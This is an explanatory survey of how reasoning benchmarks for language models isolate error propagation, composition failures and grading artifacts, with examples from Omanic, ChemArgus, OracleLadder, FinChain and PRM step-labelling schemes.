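Strong models can skip written steps that earlier models needed. In a LessWrong post, Subramani reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-hop questions without a written reasoning chain. If such a model gives only a final answer and it is wrong, there are no intermediate values to check, so the prompt has to ask for them.

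Panda and colleagues tell the model to show all intermediate steps, but they also tell it that the output must contain only the tagged answer. Perhaps as a result, gpt-oss-120b showed intermediate values in only 15.5 percent of its responses. It was the most accurate of the 15 models, at 60 percent, but its step-level results rest on that small share of responses.

Asking for the answer last also makes it more likely that the written steps produced it. In one case, Mistral 7B gave its answer, 12, before doing any work. It then computed all five values correctly, ending with 8, but repeated that the answer was 12.

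Naming the required values makes grading easy, since the grader can match the model's S5 with the reference S5. The names add no information in an arithmetic procedure, where the prompt already contains every step, but in other problems they reveal the plan. For the question about the author of *Candida*, asking for the playwright's country tells the model that it needs a country, even though it doesn't reveal that the country is Ireland. The test then measures whether the model can carry out a plan, but not whether it can find one. Asking for every intermediate result without listing them avoids this problem, but the grader must then work out which line of the response corresponds to which reference value.

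### Using new problems

A model trained on a problem may have memorized the answer or the whole worked solution. Subramani kept the reasoning and answers out of the LessWrong post for this reason. Zhang and colleagues used only papers posted between August and October 2025 and recommend replacing the problems regularly, since later models may have been trained on the same papers.

Generated problems are easier to replace. With whole-number inputs from 1 to 10, the five-step mixed procedures at look-back 1 allow 129,600 combinations of inputs and steps, so a model could conceivably have seen one before. At 95 steps there are more than 10^70 possible procedures, which makes a repeat virtually impossible. Models can still be compared fairly if they all receive the same problems, which Islam and colleagues ensure by deriving each one from a fixed random seed that doesn't depend on the model.

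With new numbers, a model can still rely on patterns it learned in training. A model trained on many addition procedures could learn to compute x + 95y, which would work on every new procedure.

### How accuracy falls as procedures get longer

Panda and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on all 55,000 problems. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters and did not include the leading commercial models. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent on 5-step procedures to 20 percent on 95-step ones.

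They also report that accuracy fell by 23.85 points as the look-back rose from 1 to 7. Their detailed results show a smaller drop, from 32.4 to 22.1 percent, but these cover only responses with visible intermediate values, which excludes most responses from gpt-oss-120b. Both figures show a decline, but its size is uncertain.

Several things other than losing track of the chain contribute to these declines:

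- **Missing answers.** The share of responses with a readable answer fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures. Among responses that did contain an answer, accuracy fell from roughly 70 to roughly 30 percent.
- **Very large and very small numbers.** Some multiplication answers have 190 digits, and dividing by a number close to zero magnifies any earlier rounding. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was 35 points higher than on multiplication and division.
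- **Exact matching.** An answer of 1,234,570 fails if the correct one is 1,234,567.891, even though it is right to six digits.

Panda and colleagues kept problems involving division by exactly zero to see how models would handle them, but excluding every problem with an infinite or undefined value changed no model's accuracy by more than half a point.

The size of the numbers affects accuracy more than the length of the procedure does, but longer procedures are harder even when the numbers stay small. On problems where every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 59.6 percent for procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 33.6 percent for those of 85 to 95 steps.

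Such figures cannot be turned into a single error rate per step. If every step carried the same risk, 63 percent accuracy after 5 steps would mean a risk of about 9 percent per step, and accuracy after 95 steps would be about 0.02 percent, but it was 20 percent. The average combines models that fail at almost any length with others that do well on long additions, and some of the procedures have shortcuts. Final answers alone cannot separate these effects.

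## Comparing runs with and without the correct intermediate results

One way to separate such effects is to give a model the same problem several times and change only the help it receives. A model that fails the *Candida* question may have named the wrong country, or it may have correctly worked out both Ireland and 35 and still picked the wrong party. If it picks the right party when given Ireland and 35, the error was probably in the earlier steps.

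The table shows four versions of the test, using the last step of that question: which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968?

| Run | What the model has when it reaches the last step |
|---|---|
| Whole problem | The full question and whatever it has written so far |
| Carried | The last sub-question and its own earlier answers, such as "England" and 35 |
| Supplied | The last sub-question and the correct answers, Ireland and 35 |
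| Roadmap | The full question and a list of things to find (the playwright, the country, the number of committees), without the answers |

If the prompts are otherwise the same, the differences in score have fairly clear meanings:

- The gain from the roadmap shows how much it helps to know which results to look for.
- The gap between the carried and supplied runs is the cost of the model's own earlier mistakes.
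- The gap between the whole-problem and carried runs shows the effect of getting the questions one at a time. It doesn't measure propagation, because the model can build on its own mistakes in both.

The second of these gaps has two parts:

carried error rate − supplied error rate = w × d

Here w is the share of problems on which the model got an earlier answer wrong, and d is how much those wrong answers raise the error rate on those problems. If w is 20 percent and d is 50 points, the gap is 10 points. It is also 10 points if w is 50 percent and d is 20 points. A small gap can therefore mean that earlier mistakes were rare or that they did little harm. (The formula assumes that a model makes equally good use of a correct answer whether it found the answer itself or received it.)

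### Why the last step of Omanic is hard

Gu and colleagues compared the two runs on the 967 four-step questions in *Omanic*. When models answered without writing out their reasoning, supplying the correct answers to the earlier steps lowered their error rate on step 4 from 33.0 to 28.3 percent. Most of the difficulty of the last step therefore does not come from earlier errors.

The size of the gap is less certain. Gu and colleagues also list step-by-step accuracies for 15 models, with the correct earlier answers written into each sub-question. In that list, the models' average error rate at step 4 is about 35 percent, rather than 28.3 percent. The two sets of figures may cover different models or questions. Both support the conclusion that the last step is hard even without earlier mistakes.

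The gap is small even though the models seem to have made earlier mistakes fairly often. The same 15 models averaged 89, 84 and 84 percent on the first three steps, which suggests that they got at least one of these steps wrong on about a third of the questions. If so, a gap of 4.7 points would mean that an earlier mistake raised the error rate at step 4 by only about 14 points.

The multiple-choice format may explain why the harm was so limited. The options for the *Candida* question are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin. A model that had misidentified Shaw as English would still infer from these options that the country was probably Ireland. Without them, the same mistake could do much more harm.

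The way Gu and colleagues built the dataset may also have made the last step harder than the others. They discarded questions that at least two of four small models answered correctly. Because the answer to the last sub-question is also the answer to the whole question, this filter tends to remove questions with easy last steps. Gu and colleagues attribute the weak results at step 4 to an inherent bottleneck in combining several facts, but the filter could account for some of the weakness.

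When models had answered all four sub-questions correctly, they still got only about 60 percent of the full questions right without written reasoning. This shortfall is the compositionality gap. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on these questions by 21.9 points, but it made almost no difference (−0.7 points) when a model had got three of the four sub-questions wrong. Written reasoning seems to help models combine facts they know, but not make up for facts they don't know.

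### Three ways of running ChemArgus

*ChemArgus* includes a whole-problem run of its chemistry problems as well as the carried and supplied runs. Guo and colleagues mark all three with the same scheme, so the scores are in the same unit. With images, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 23.2 percent of available marks on whole problems, 28.8 percent in the carried run and 30.4 percent in the supplied run. The table gives some of the other results. In the text versions, written descriptions replace the images.

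| Model and input | Whole problem | Carried | Supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, images | 23.2 | 28.8 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, text | 46.5 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, images | 53.8 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, text | 61.5 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, text | 25.0 | 25.0 | 27.6 |

Guo and colleagues interpret the gaps inconsistently. Where they define the three runs, they say the first gap (5.6 points for GPT-5.6-Sol) measures the effect of error propagation and the second (1.6 points) measures the effect of integration, meaning planning and combining the parts. In their abstract and conclusion, they say the low whole-problem score shows the effect of integration.

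The abstract's version fits the design better, since a model can build on an early mistake in both the whole-problem run and the carried run. In the carried run, however, the model sees one subquestion at a time and answers each in a separate response. Either difference could change the score. For instance, a model that has to answer everything in one response might write less about each part.

The second gap is closer to a measure of propagation, because correct results replace the model's own. But the supplied run also removes the earlier subquestions, the model's working and any results from further back, which could lower the score. It also shows the model what a standard answer looks like, which could raise the score. The 1.6 points are the net effect of all these changes. A cleaner test would replace only the model's answers in the carried run with correct ones and keep everything else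 the same.

Claude Opus 5 scored 5.5 points higher with the correct intermediate results when it worked from images, but no higher when it worked from text. It may have misread some images early in a problem, and the supplied results may have corrected those misreadings. If so, some of the errors that carried through to later steps began as misread images rather than mistakes in chemistry.

Over all 25 combinations of model and input, the first gap averages 3.7 points and the second 1.6. Both are small compared with the marks that models lose in the supplied run, where the best score is 64.9 percent. So most of the lost marks seem to come from the subquestions themselves, although some subquestions may need results from further back that the model no longer has.

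### Giving the plan first, then the answers

Neither benchmark shows whether a model failed because it didn't know which intermediate results to look for. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method named OracleLadder. A "teacher" model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads a mathematics problem and its reference solution and writes a roadmap, which is a list of sub-goals, or milestones, each with an answer that a program can check.

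The model tries the full problem with no help, then with the roadmap, then with the roadmap and the milestone answers. In a separate test, it tries each milestone on its own. It gets eight attempts at every task, and one correct attempt counts as solving it.

The main experiment tested six models on 354 problems. Together, the milestone test and the three levels of help divide the failures into five categories. The table gives the number of problems in each category for three of the models. MilestoneRL-2K is an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Wang and colleagues trained with rewards for milestones as well as final answers.

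| Solves every milestone alone? | Least help that solves the full problem | Category | MilestoneRL-2K | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | None | Solved directly | 96 | 161 | 143 |
| Yes | Roadmap | Roadmap gap | 40 | 33 | 25 |
| Yes | Roadmap and answers | Milestone-execution gap | 19 | 14 | 6 |
| Yes | Never solved | Composition gap | 167 | 118 | 125 |
| No | Roadmap, with or without answers | Missing-milestone gap | 10 | 6 | 9 |
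| No | Never solved | Capability gap | 22 | 22 | 46 |

A longer prompt might help a model whatever it contains, so Wang and colleagues included several controls. One gave the model the roadmap of a different problem. Another gave general advice to split the problem into steps. A third kept the correct roadmap but took the milestone answers from other problems. The next table shows how many of the 354 problems each model solved.

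| What the model received | MilestoneRL-2K | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 96 | 161 | 143 |
| Roadmap of another problem | 78 | 163 | 140 |
| General advice | 96 | 164 | 152 |
| Correct roadmap | 123 | 183 | 169 |
| Correct roadmap, wrong answers | 119 | 187 | 160 |
| Correct roadmap, correct answers | 140 | 194 | 163 |

The correct roadmap helped all six models significantly more than either the wrong roadmap or the general advice, so the benefit came from its content. This doesn't prove that the models had failed at planning, because a milestone can also contain a mathematical hint, such as an instruction to rewrite an equation as a product of two factors.

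The answers had surprisingly little effect. MilestoneRL-2K solved 17 more problems when given the correct answers as well as the roadmap, but DeepSeek-V3.1 solved six fewer. Wrong answers also did little harm. For three of the six models, including gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in results between correct and wrong answers could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models can recover from a wrong answer if they have enough room to reason.

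The method also distinguishes between models with similar accuracy. Without help, DeepSeek-V3.1 was right on 28.4 percent of its attempts, compared with 25.7 percent for gpt-oss-20b. But gpt-oss-20b solved more problems at least once, both with and without help.

### How much of the composition gap is composition?

The composition gap is the largest of the five categories for every model, covering 33 to 48 percent of the problems. Models therefore seem to fail often at combining intermediate results, even when they can find each one and are given all of them, though there are several reasons to doubt that this failure is so common.

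The first is how Wang and colleagues chose the problems. They began with 2,000 and obtained valid roadmaps for 1,024. They then kept only the problems that Qwen3-8B-Base had failed in all eight attempts even though it had solved every milestone at least once. That left 731, of which 354 had at least two milestones to test. Qwen3-8B-Base had therefore already shown something like a composition gap on every problem in the set.

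Wang and colleagues reply that the category is also the largest for models unrelated to Qwen. They repeated the selection with each of the six models in turn, and the ranking of the others stayed similar. However, these new selections all came from the same 354 problems, so they could not remove the effect of the original choice. Wang and colleagues accept that the percentages describe this set, not mathematics problems in general.

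Their tests on other datasets show how much the selection of problems matters. They took problems from MATH500 and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions that Qwen3-8B had failed in four attempts, without requiring it to solve the milestones. The roadmap helped again, and on the 38 AIME problems the model solved 17 with the correct roadmap, 5 with each control and 2 with no help. But only one of the AIME problems and none of the 35 MATH500 problems showed a composition gap. Qwen3-8B almost never solved every milestone, so nearly all its remaining failures counted as capability gaps.

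This is partly because these roadmaps were longer, with about five milestones to test instead of two. A model has to solve every milestone to pass, so a more detailed roadmap makes the test harder. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they had a different teacher, Inkling, write new roadmaps for 39 of the original problems. With the old roadmaps, gpt-oss-20b passed the milestone test on 35 problems, and 12 were in the composition gap. With the new ones, it passed on two, and none of those 12 stayed in the gap. Seven of them stayed when the test required only half the milestones.

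Switching between the two teachers had much less effect on whether a roadmap let the model solve the full problem, and the result was the same on 83 percent of 53 problems. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the five categories only between roadmaps of similar detail.

Counting one success in eight attempts as a solution can also credit a model with steps it usually gets wrong. A model that solves a milestone 30 percent of the time has a 94 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. With two such milestones, it would pass the whole test 89 percent of the time.

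Wang and colleagues tried stricter thresholds for MilestoneRL-2K. When they required five correct attempts instead of one, the number of problems counted as unsolved rose from 189 to 286, and the order of the outcomes stayed the same. But they changed the threshold only for the full problem. Raising it for the milestones would have moved problems from the composition gap to the capability gap.

The low threshold also makes individual results noisy. MilestoneRL-2K solved 165 problems in at least one of the three main conditions, but only 140 with the roadmap and correct answers. It solved the other 25 with less help but failed all eight attempts with the most help. The extra text may have hindered the model on some of these, but many are probably due to luck.

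The milestone test also leaves out the last step of each roadmap, an integration step that turns the milestone results into the final answer. Wang and colleagues neither show this step to the model nor test it separately, because its answer is the answer to the problem. A model that solves every milestone can therefore still fail at the last step, and it may fail because that step is the hardest part of the problem, not because it has any special difficulty in combining results.

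To see what the category contained, two of the researchers read 100 problems that MilestoneRL-2K had never solved. They put them into five groups:

- In 50, the roadmap left out a necessary step.
- In 26, the reference answer was faulty or ambiguous.
- In 18, the roadmap was complete and the model had failed to combine the results.
- In 5, the problem was beyond the model.
- In 1, a milestone made no sense without the original problem.

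When the two readers disagreed, they blamed the data rather than the model, so 18 is a conservative count. Wang and colleagues put the upper limit at 74 by counting nearly everything they could not firmly explain another way. If the sample is representative, this model fails at composition on about 10 to 40 percent of the 354 problems, compared with the 47 percent in its composition gap.

Further checks cast doubt on even the 18 clearest cases. MilestoneRL-2K solved 11 of them at least once in a new set of attempts. Wang and colleagues later gave the 18 problems, with all the milestone answers, to an ordinary version of Qwen3-8B and to gpt-oss-20b, and marked the responses by hand. Qwen3-8B solved 16 and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18. Five of the problems had faulty reference answers.

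In one case that held up well, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones of a problem about an area in all eight attempts. When given both answers, it still failed the full problem eight times, answering 5 or 65/4 instead of 19/4. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b succeeded six times out of eight. A model can therefore fail a problem even when it has the correct intermediate results, but a few cases like this cannot show how often that happens.

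Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect of grading errors for all six models. GPT-5.5 reviewed the problems in the composition gap and attributed 22 to 29 percent of them to errors in the grading program or the reference answer. Without these, the composition gap covers 24 to 37 percent of the 354 problems and is still the largest category. The correction is rough, because GPT-5.5 flagged only six of the 20 problems in the review that the human readers had attributed to faulty answers.

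A small programming experiment supports the idea that incomplete roadmaps account for much of the gap, though its ten problems are too few to settle the matter. The milestones were helper functions, and the teacher had to show that they could be assembled into a program that passed the tests, so the roadmaps could not be missing a step. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 6.5 percent of attempts with no help, 41.2 percent with a plan, and 88.8 percent with the plan and working helper functions. With the most help, it solved all ten problems at least once, leaving no composition gap.

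### When the supplied answers are wrong or reveal too much

A run that supplies intermediate answers depends on those answers being correct. One of the 18 problems had wrong milestone answers, and Qwen3-8B followed them to a wrong result every time. Several of gpt-oss-20b's eight attempts identified a contradiction between the milestone answers and the problem, and seven reached the true answer. Scoring against the faulty reference answer would have marked those seven attempts wrong.

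Another example in the same work has two faults at once. Josef travels 60 km in an hour and a half, first by train at 50 km/h and then by bike. His distance and speed on the bike are whole numbers, and the question is how long he rode. The first two milestones lead to the equation

(50 − r)(v + 15) = 750

where v is the distance by bike in kilometres and r is the speed in km/h. The third milestone lists the possible pairs (v, r) as (10, 20), (35, 15) and (60, 10). Only the first of these satisfies the equation. The correct pairs are (10, 20), (15, 25) and (35, 35), which give rides of 30, 36 and 60 minutes.

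The fourth milestone gives the final answer, "30,36,60". The model solved this problem in two of eight attempts when it had the milestone answers, and never without them. It could have copied the answer from the fourth milestone, so these two successes don't show whether it could combine the other milestones.

This roadmap came from a first attempt to repair the incomplete ones. Wang and colleagues rejected that attempt because of the leak. With its 47 roadmaps, the model failed on only 3 problems. When they wrote new roadmaps in which no milestone matched the final answer, it failed on 28 of 45. Of the original 354 problems, 16 had a milestone equivalent to the final answer, but removing the affected successes changed no model's count by more than two.

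The leak can be less obvious when answers change little from step to step. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides medical exam cases into stages such as the patient's history, the physical examination and the laboratory results. At each stage, the model receives the new findings and the experts' lists of suspected disorders from earlier stages, with their reasons, and then gives its own list.

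Sometimes the new findings aren't decisive, and the experts keep their previous list. The supplied answer is then also correct for the current step, so a model can get full credit by copying it. One could check for this by scoring a program that always repeats the previous list. Only the part of a model's score above that baseline would be evidence of diagnostic reasoning.

### Keeping results that pass a check

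Outside a benchmark, there is usually no answer key to supply the correct intermediate results, but a system can still check its own results, keep those that pass and retry the rest. Such a run falls between a carried run, where the model continues from its own results, and a supplied run, where it is given the correct ones. It is a carried run if the check accepts everything, and close to a supplied run if the check never accepts a wrong result.

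Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out how good the check needs to be. In their model, a system tries each step up to k times and keeps the first result that passes. If none passes, it gives up on the whole task. Suppose that, as long as the earlier results are right, each attempt has a chance r of being rejected and a share a of the accepted results are wrong. The chance of completing n steps with every result correct is then at least

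[(1 − r^k)(1 − a)]^n

The first factor is the chance that at least one result passes within k attempts, and the second is the chance that the accepted result is right. More attempts increase only the first, so a result that passes is just as likely to be wrong as before.

With 100 steps, 12 attempts per step and half of all attempts rejected, the formula gives about 96 percent if 1 accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. If 1 in 100 is wrong, it gives 36 percent, and doubling the attempts raises this only to 37 percent. To guarantee 95 percent over 100 steps, fewer than about 1 accepted result in 1,950 can be wrong. These are worst-case figures because they assume the system never recovers from a wrong result. A system that corrects its mistakes could reach the same percentages with a weaker check.

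The result also has to contain everything that later steps need. If a system passes on both the answer and the reasoning but checks only the answer, a mistake in the reasoning may carry over into the next step.

The experiments in the same study do not test this formula, but one of them gives a reason to interpret supplied runs cautiously. Liu and colleagues paired unrelated mathematics problems and measured how often four distilled DeepSeek models solved the second problem. The models solved it 36.2 percent of the time with nothing from the first problem in the prompt, 57.2 percent with the first problem's answer, and 58.3 percent with both its answer and its reasoning.

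The first answer was useless for solving the second problem, so its content cannot explain the 21-point gain. As Liu and colleagues point out, the prompts also had different instructions, and this may account for much of the difference. The gain is far larger than the 4.7 points in *Omanic* or the 1.6 points for GPT-5.6-Sol in *ChemArgus*. A supplied run therefore needs a control with the same instructions and layout but an irrelevant answer, similar to the wrong-answer control in OracleLadder.

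## Labelling every step

A supplied run needs a correct answer for every step, and a search for the first wrong step needs a way to tell right steps from wrong ones. Researchers get these reference values and labels by writing a program that computes each value, asking people to judge each step, or giving a judge model a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A program costs almost nothing to run once someone has written and checked it, but it works only for steps with a computable result. People can label any kind of reasoning, but they are slow and often disagree. A judge model is cheaper than a person, but someone still has to measure how often it is wrong.

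### Computing the values with a program

Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025), in *FINCHAIN*, generate finance problems from templates, which are short Python programs. One template picks a principal between $1,000 and $7,000, a yearly rate between 2 and 8 percent and a term of one to three years. It inserts these numbers into a question about the interest on an investment with quarterly compounding. The same program then computes the answer in two steps:

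future value = P × (1 + r ÷ 400)^(4t)

interest = future value − P

Here P is the principal, r is the yearly rate in percent and t is the number of years. For $5,000 at 6 percent over two years, the future value is $5,632.46 and the interest is $632.46. The question gives the model the principal, rate and term but withholds the future value, which is the intermediate result. Running the template again with a new random seed produces a new question with its answer and intermediate result.

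FinChain has 290 templates, five for each of 58 topics, and Xie and colleagues tested models on ten problems from each template. The problems average two steps at the basic level and four at the advanced level. A language model helped to draft the templates, and ten people with training in finance or related fields reviewed them. The reviewers found faults in 29 of the 290 templates. Most often these involved units and rounding, but five templates used the wrong formula. All ten reviewers checked the first 20 templates, but only one checked each of the other 270. Any fault that this reviewer missed would affect all ten problems from the template.

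*RusFinChain* (Arabov, 2026) applies the same method to 5,280 problems in Russian and describes the problems as mathematically sound because their templates are sound. But the reference value in the paper's worked example is wrong. For 50,000 rubles invested for two years at 7.5 percent, compounded quarterly, the paper gives a final value of 58,123.45 rubles, while the formula above gives 58,011.08.

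A program can also check a step without a reference value. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step of a logical deduction into a separate statement and uses the logic solver Z3 to check whether the statement is valid. A valid step passes whatever route the solution takes, as long as the step can be translated into formal logic.

### What counts as a step

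The grader also has to work out which part of a response each reference value belongs to. The same reasoning can have a different correct prefix depending on how the model splits it into lines. Run A, the arithmetic example with its mistake at S5, has one step per line and a correct prefix of 40 percent. If the model had written S3 and S4 on one line, one of four lines would come before the error, and the correct prefix would be 25 percent. If it had written "divide S4 by S2" and "4 ÷ 2 = 3" on separate lines, the correct prefix would be 50 percent.

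Most graders split responses at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026). This can cut a calculation or a list of cases in half, and it fails when a model uses single line breaks. A language model can split the text by meaning instead, but it may choose different boundaries each time or change the wording. *Reasoning Jury* splits at a blank line only if it follows the end of a sentence. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao and colleagues) uses a language model instructed to copy the text exactly and to aim for 5 to 12 steps in most chains.

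Xie and colleagues ask the model to number its steps. If it doesn't, GPT-4.1 splits the response. They then compare the response with the reference solution using a measure called ChainEval, which works as follows:

1. A text encoder scores how similar each step of the response is to each reference step, from 0 to 1.
2. If the values of two steps differ by more than 5 percent, the score for that pair becomes 0.
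3. An algorithm called dynamic time warping pairs up the two lists at the lowest total cost. It must keep the steps in order and use every step at least once, but it can pair one step with several others.
4. The alignment score is 1 minus the average cost of a pair.
5. The alignment score counts for 90 percent of the result. A final answer within 5 percent of the correct one earns the other 10 percent.

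Suppose a model answers the $5,000 question in three steps. It gives the quarterly rate as 1.5 percent, the future value as $5,632.46 and the interest as $632.46. The reference solution has only the last two steps. The algorithm has to pair the quarterly rate with something, so it uses the reference future value, and the values don't match. It then pairs the two future values and the two interest amounts.

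If the penalty for a pair is 1 minus its score, and the matching steps have a text similarity of 0.9, the penalties are 1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average is 0.4, so the alignment score is 0.6. A response with no mistakes therefore scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64, or 64 percent.

The table gives the results for this and four other imaginary responses, on the same assumptions.

| Response | Values | Correct? | ChainEval |
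|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference steps | $5,632.46, $632.46 | Yes | 91 |
| States the quarterly rate first | 1.5%, $5,632.46, $632.46 | Yes | 64 |
| Finds the growth factor, subtracts 1 and multiplies by P | 1.1265, $632.46 | Yes | 50.5 |
| Compounds once a year instead of quarterly | $5,618.00, $618.00 | No | 91 |
| Uses simple interest | $5,600.00, $600.00 | No | 40.5 |

A correct response can lose many points for adding a step or using another valid method. What counts as a step varies even between FinChain's templates. The basic template includes the quarterly rate in the future value calculation, while an advanced template on compound interest makes the periodic rate a separate step.

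The 5 percent tolerance causes the opposite problem. Compounding once a year is wrong, but both resulting values are close enough to pass. With simple interest, the mistake is in the first step, but the future value is off by only 0.6 percent, so it passes. Subtracting the principal leaves the same $32.46 error in a much smaller number, so the interest is off by 5.1 percent and fails. A grader looking for the first wrong value would blame the subtraction, which was correct.

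Xie and colleagues chose 5 percent partly because auditors generally treat smaller deviations as immaterial. That tolerance may be reasonable for judging whether an answer is good enough to use, but finding the first error requires a much tighter one.

These problems make the published scores hard to interpret. GPT-5-mini had the highest ChainEval score of the models tested on the full benchmark, at 67.2 percent, and got 80.3 percent of final answers right. Xie and colleagues cite the scores as evidence that even leading models struggle with financial reasoning. But when they read GPT-5-mini's responses to 200 questions, they found that most were correct, so much of the gap between its score and 100 percent could come from wording and extra steps.

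They also compared ChainEval with experts' ratings of the reasoning in 100 responses. The rank correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.47 for ROUGE-2, a measure of word overlap. This supports ChainEval as a general measure of quality, but it doesn't show that ChainEval can detect bad reasoning behind a right answer, because the experts' ratings of the reasoning and of the answers had a correlation above 0.94.

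Arabov makes the matching more flexible. A value gets less credit the further it is from the reference, and a step can match several reference steps to different degrees, even out of order. The new scores correlate somewhat better with whether the final answer is right, at about 0.48 compared with 0.38 to 0.46 for the original. But this correlation is a weak test of a step-level measure, which is supposed to detect what the final answer doesn't show.

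A grader can avoid matching by asking for each value by name. *PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) shows models 450 engineering plots and asks for a fixed list of numbers about each. Some are final answers, and others, called checkpoints, are intermediate readings such as the height of a peak. The program that draws each plot also computes the correct numbers. If a checkpoint is wrong, the model probably misread the plot, and if only the final answer is wrong, it probably miscalculated afterwards.

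GPT-4o got 68 percent of checkpoints right but only 57 percent of final values, which suggests that it often read a plot correctly and then failed to finish the calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on final values (83 percent) than on checkpoints (77 percent), which would be odd if every final value depended on the checkpoints and all were equally hard to get right. The two averages are therefore not directly comparable, and a researcher would need to compare checkpoints with final values plot by plot.

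Small misreadings can also look like miscalculations. The bandwidth of a filter is the distance between two points on its frequency curve. Suppose these are at 900 and 1,100 hertz, and a model reads them as 880 and 1,120. Each reading is off by about 2 percent and might be marked correct, but the bandwidth comes out as 240 hertz instead of 200, a 20 percent error. Ravishankara suggests that small errors of this kind contribute to the low scores on these plots, where models got 7 to 23 percent of final values right.

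### Labels from people and judges

If no program can compute the correct values, someone has to judge the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues gave annotators a grade-school problem, the reference solution and a model's solution. The annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. The researchers labelled every step before it correct and the rest incorrect. They discarded about 20 percent of the data because the annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

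Large-scale human labelling began the following year with PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder mathematics problems. Annotators stopped at the first wrong step in each solution. Its creators used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. From many attempts at each problem, this model picked a correct one for 78 percent of a sample from MATH, a set of competition problems. A reward model trained only on final answers did significantly worse.

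Human labels can be noisy even for easy problems. Uesato and colleagues had people check solutions that had reached the right answer. For one model, 7.9 percent of these solutions were counted as containing a mistake if two annotators had to agree on it, but 31.7 percent were if one annotator was enough. For their best model, the range was 0 to 6.8 percent.

Labelling is harder when a model uses tools, because a step may be reasonable and still achieve nothing. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs in which models searched the web, called software functions or dealt with simulated customers. Two trained annotators labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1), and agreed on 89 percent of them. They could see labels from three language models, which may have raised their agreement. A separate group relabelled 100 of the runs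 without seeing the models' labels and matched the final labels on 84 percent of steps.

A judge's labels depend heavily on the rubric. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) has three grades. A GOOD step is correct, easy to verify and sensible in context, even if it doesn't end up leading to the answer. An OK step is correct but adds little. A step that would take extensive effort to verify is BAD even if it is correct, so the first BAD step in a solution may not contain an error.

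Vague criteria also make labels less consistent. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses the model QwQ-32B to label the steps of systems that search for information before answering. The researchers labelled 50 runs themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84 percent of steps. They also had a stronger model check QwQ-32B's labels, and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The rubric asked whether reasoning steps gave "new useful information", which is much harder to judge than whether an answer is correct. However, only 10 percent of the steps in that check were reasoning steps.

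Judges cost much less than experts, and some cost much less than others. Wang, Singh and colleagues had three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b examine each solution and combined their findings. This cost 8 to 16 percent as much as using Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

Zhao and colleagues use two models from different developers to label every step. When the models agree on a whole chain, their labels usually stand, and people check only a sample of 200 such chains. When the models disagree, two people label the chain, and if they also disagree, a third person decides. This saves human time for the hard cases, but it will miss most of the mistakes that both models make.

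### Labelling the steps after an error

As run A showed, a grader can judge whether each step after an error follows from its premises, or mark the step wrong if it relies on the error. The grader can also stop labelling at the error, as in PRM800K and ProcessBench. The table compares these three rules.

| Step | Model's value | Stop at the first error | Judge each step on its own premises | Wrong if it relies on the error |
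|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 6 | Right | Right | Right |
| S4 | 4 | Right | Right | Right |
| S5 | 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| S6 | 18 | No label | Right | Wrong |
| S7 | 14 | No label | Right | Wrong |
| Share of labelled steps that are right | | 67% | 80% | 40% |

The share of correct steps in the same response ranges from 40 to 80 percent depending on the benchmark's rules, so this measure can't be used to compare benchmarks with different rules.

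Uesato and colleagues mark every step after the first error as incorrect, which gives run A the same labels as the reliance rule. The two rules would differ if the procedure had another step, S8 = S3 + S4, which doesn't use S5. The correct value of S8 is 10, but Uesato and colleagues would label even an answer of 10 incorrect, because they label a step correct only if all the steps so far are correct.

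Judging each step on its own premises helps show whether a model makes new mistakes after the first one. *BioPRM* (2026) does this for laboratory protocols. It marks a step as wrong only if the step itself contains a fault, regardless of errors in earlier steps.

The reliance rule shows how much of the later work an error affected. Zhao and colleagues use a version of it. Under their full guidelines, a later step is still correct if it merely restates or organizes what came before, but wrong if it uses the earlier error to reach a new conclusion. S6 would be wrong because it uses the false value 3 to compute 18, and S7 would be wrong too.

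Where possible, Zhao and colleagues also give a step that relies on an earlier mistake the same error type as that mistake. For example, if a model reports a dog bark that isn't in the recording and later uses it to choose an answer, both steps count as "existence errors", meaning false claims about which sounds are present. The choice of answer does not count as a reasoning error, because the reasoning was sound apart from its reliance on that false claim.

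This makes it easier to trace a wrong answer to its cause, but it also means one mistake can be counted several times. If three later steps rely on the dog bark, the chain contributes four existence errors. In the full dataset, 32 percent of wrong steps are existence errors and 9 percent are reasoning errors. These figures give more weight to mistakes that many later steps rely on, so they don't show how often each type of error came first.

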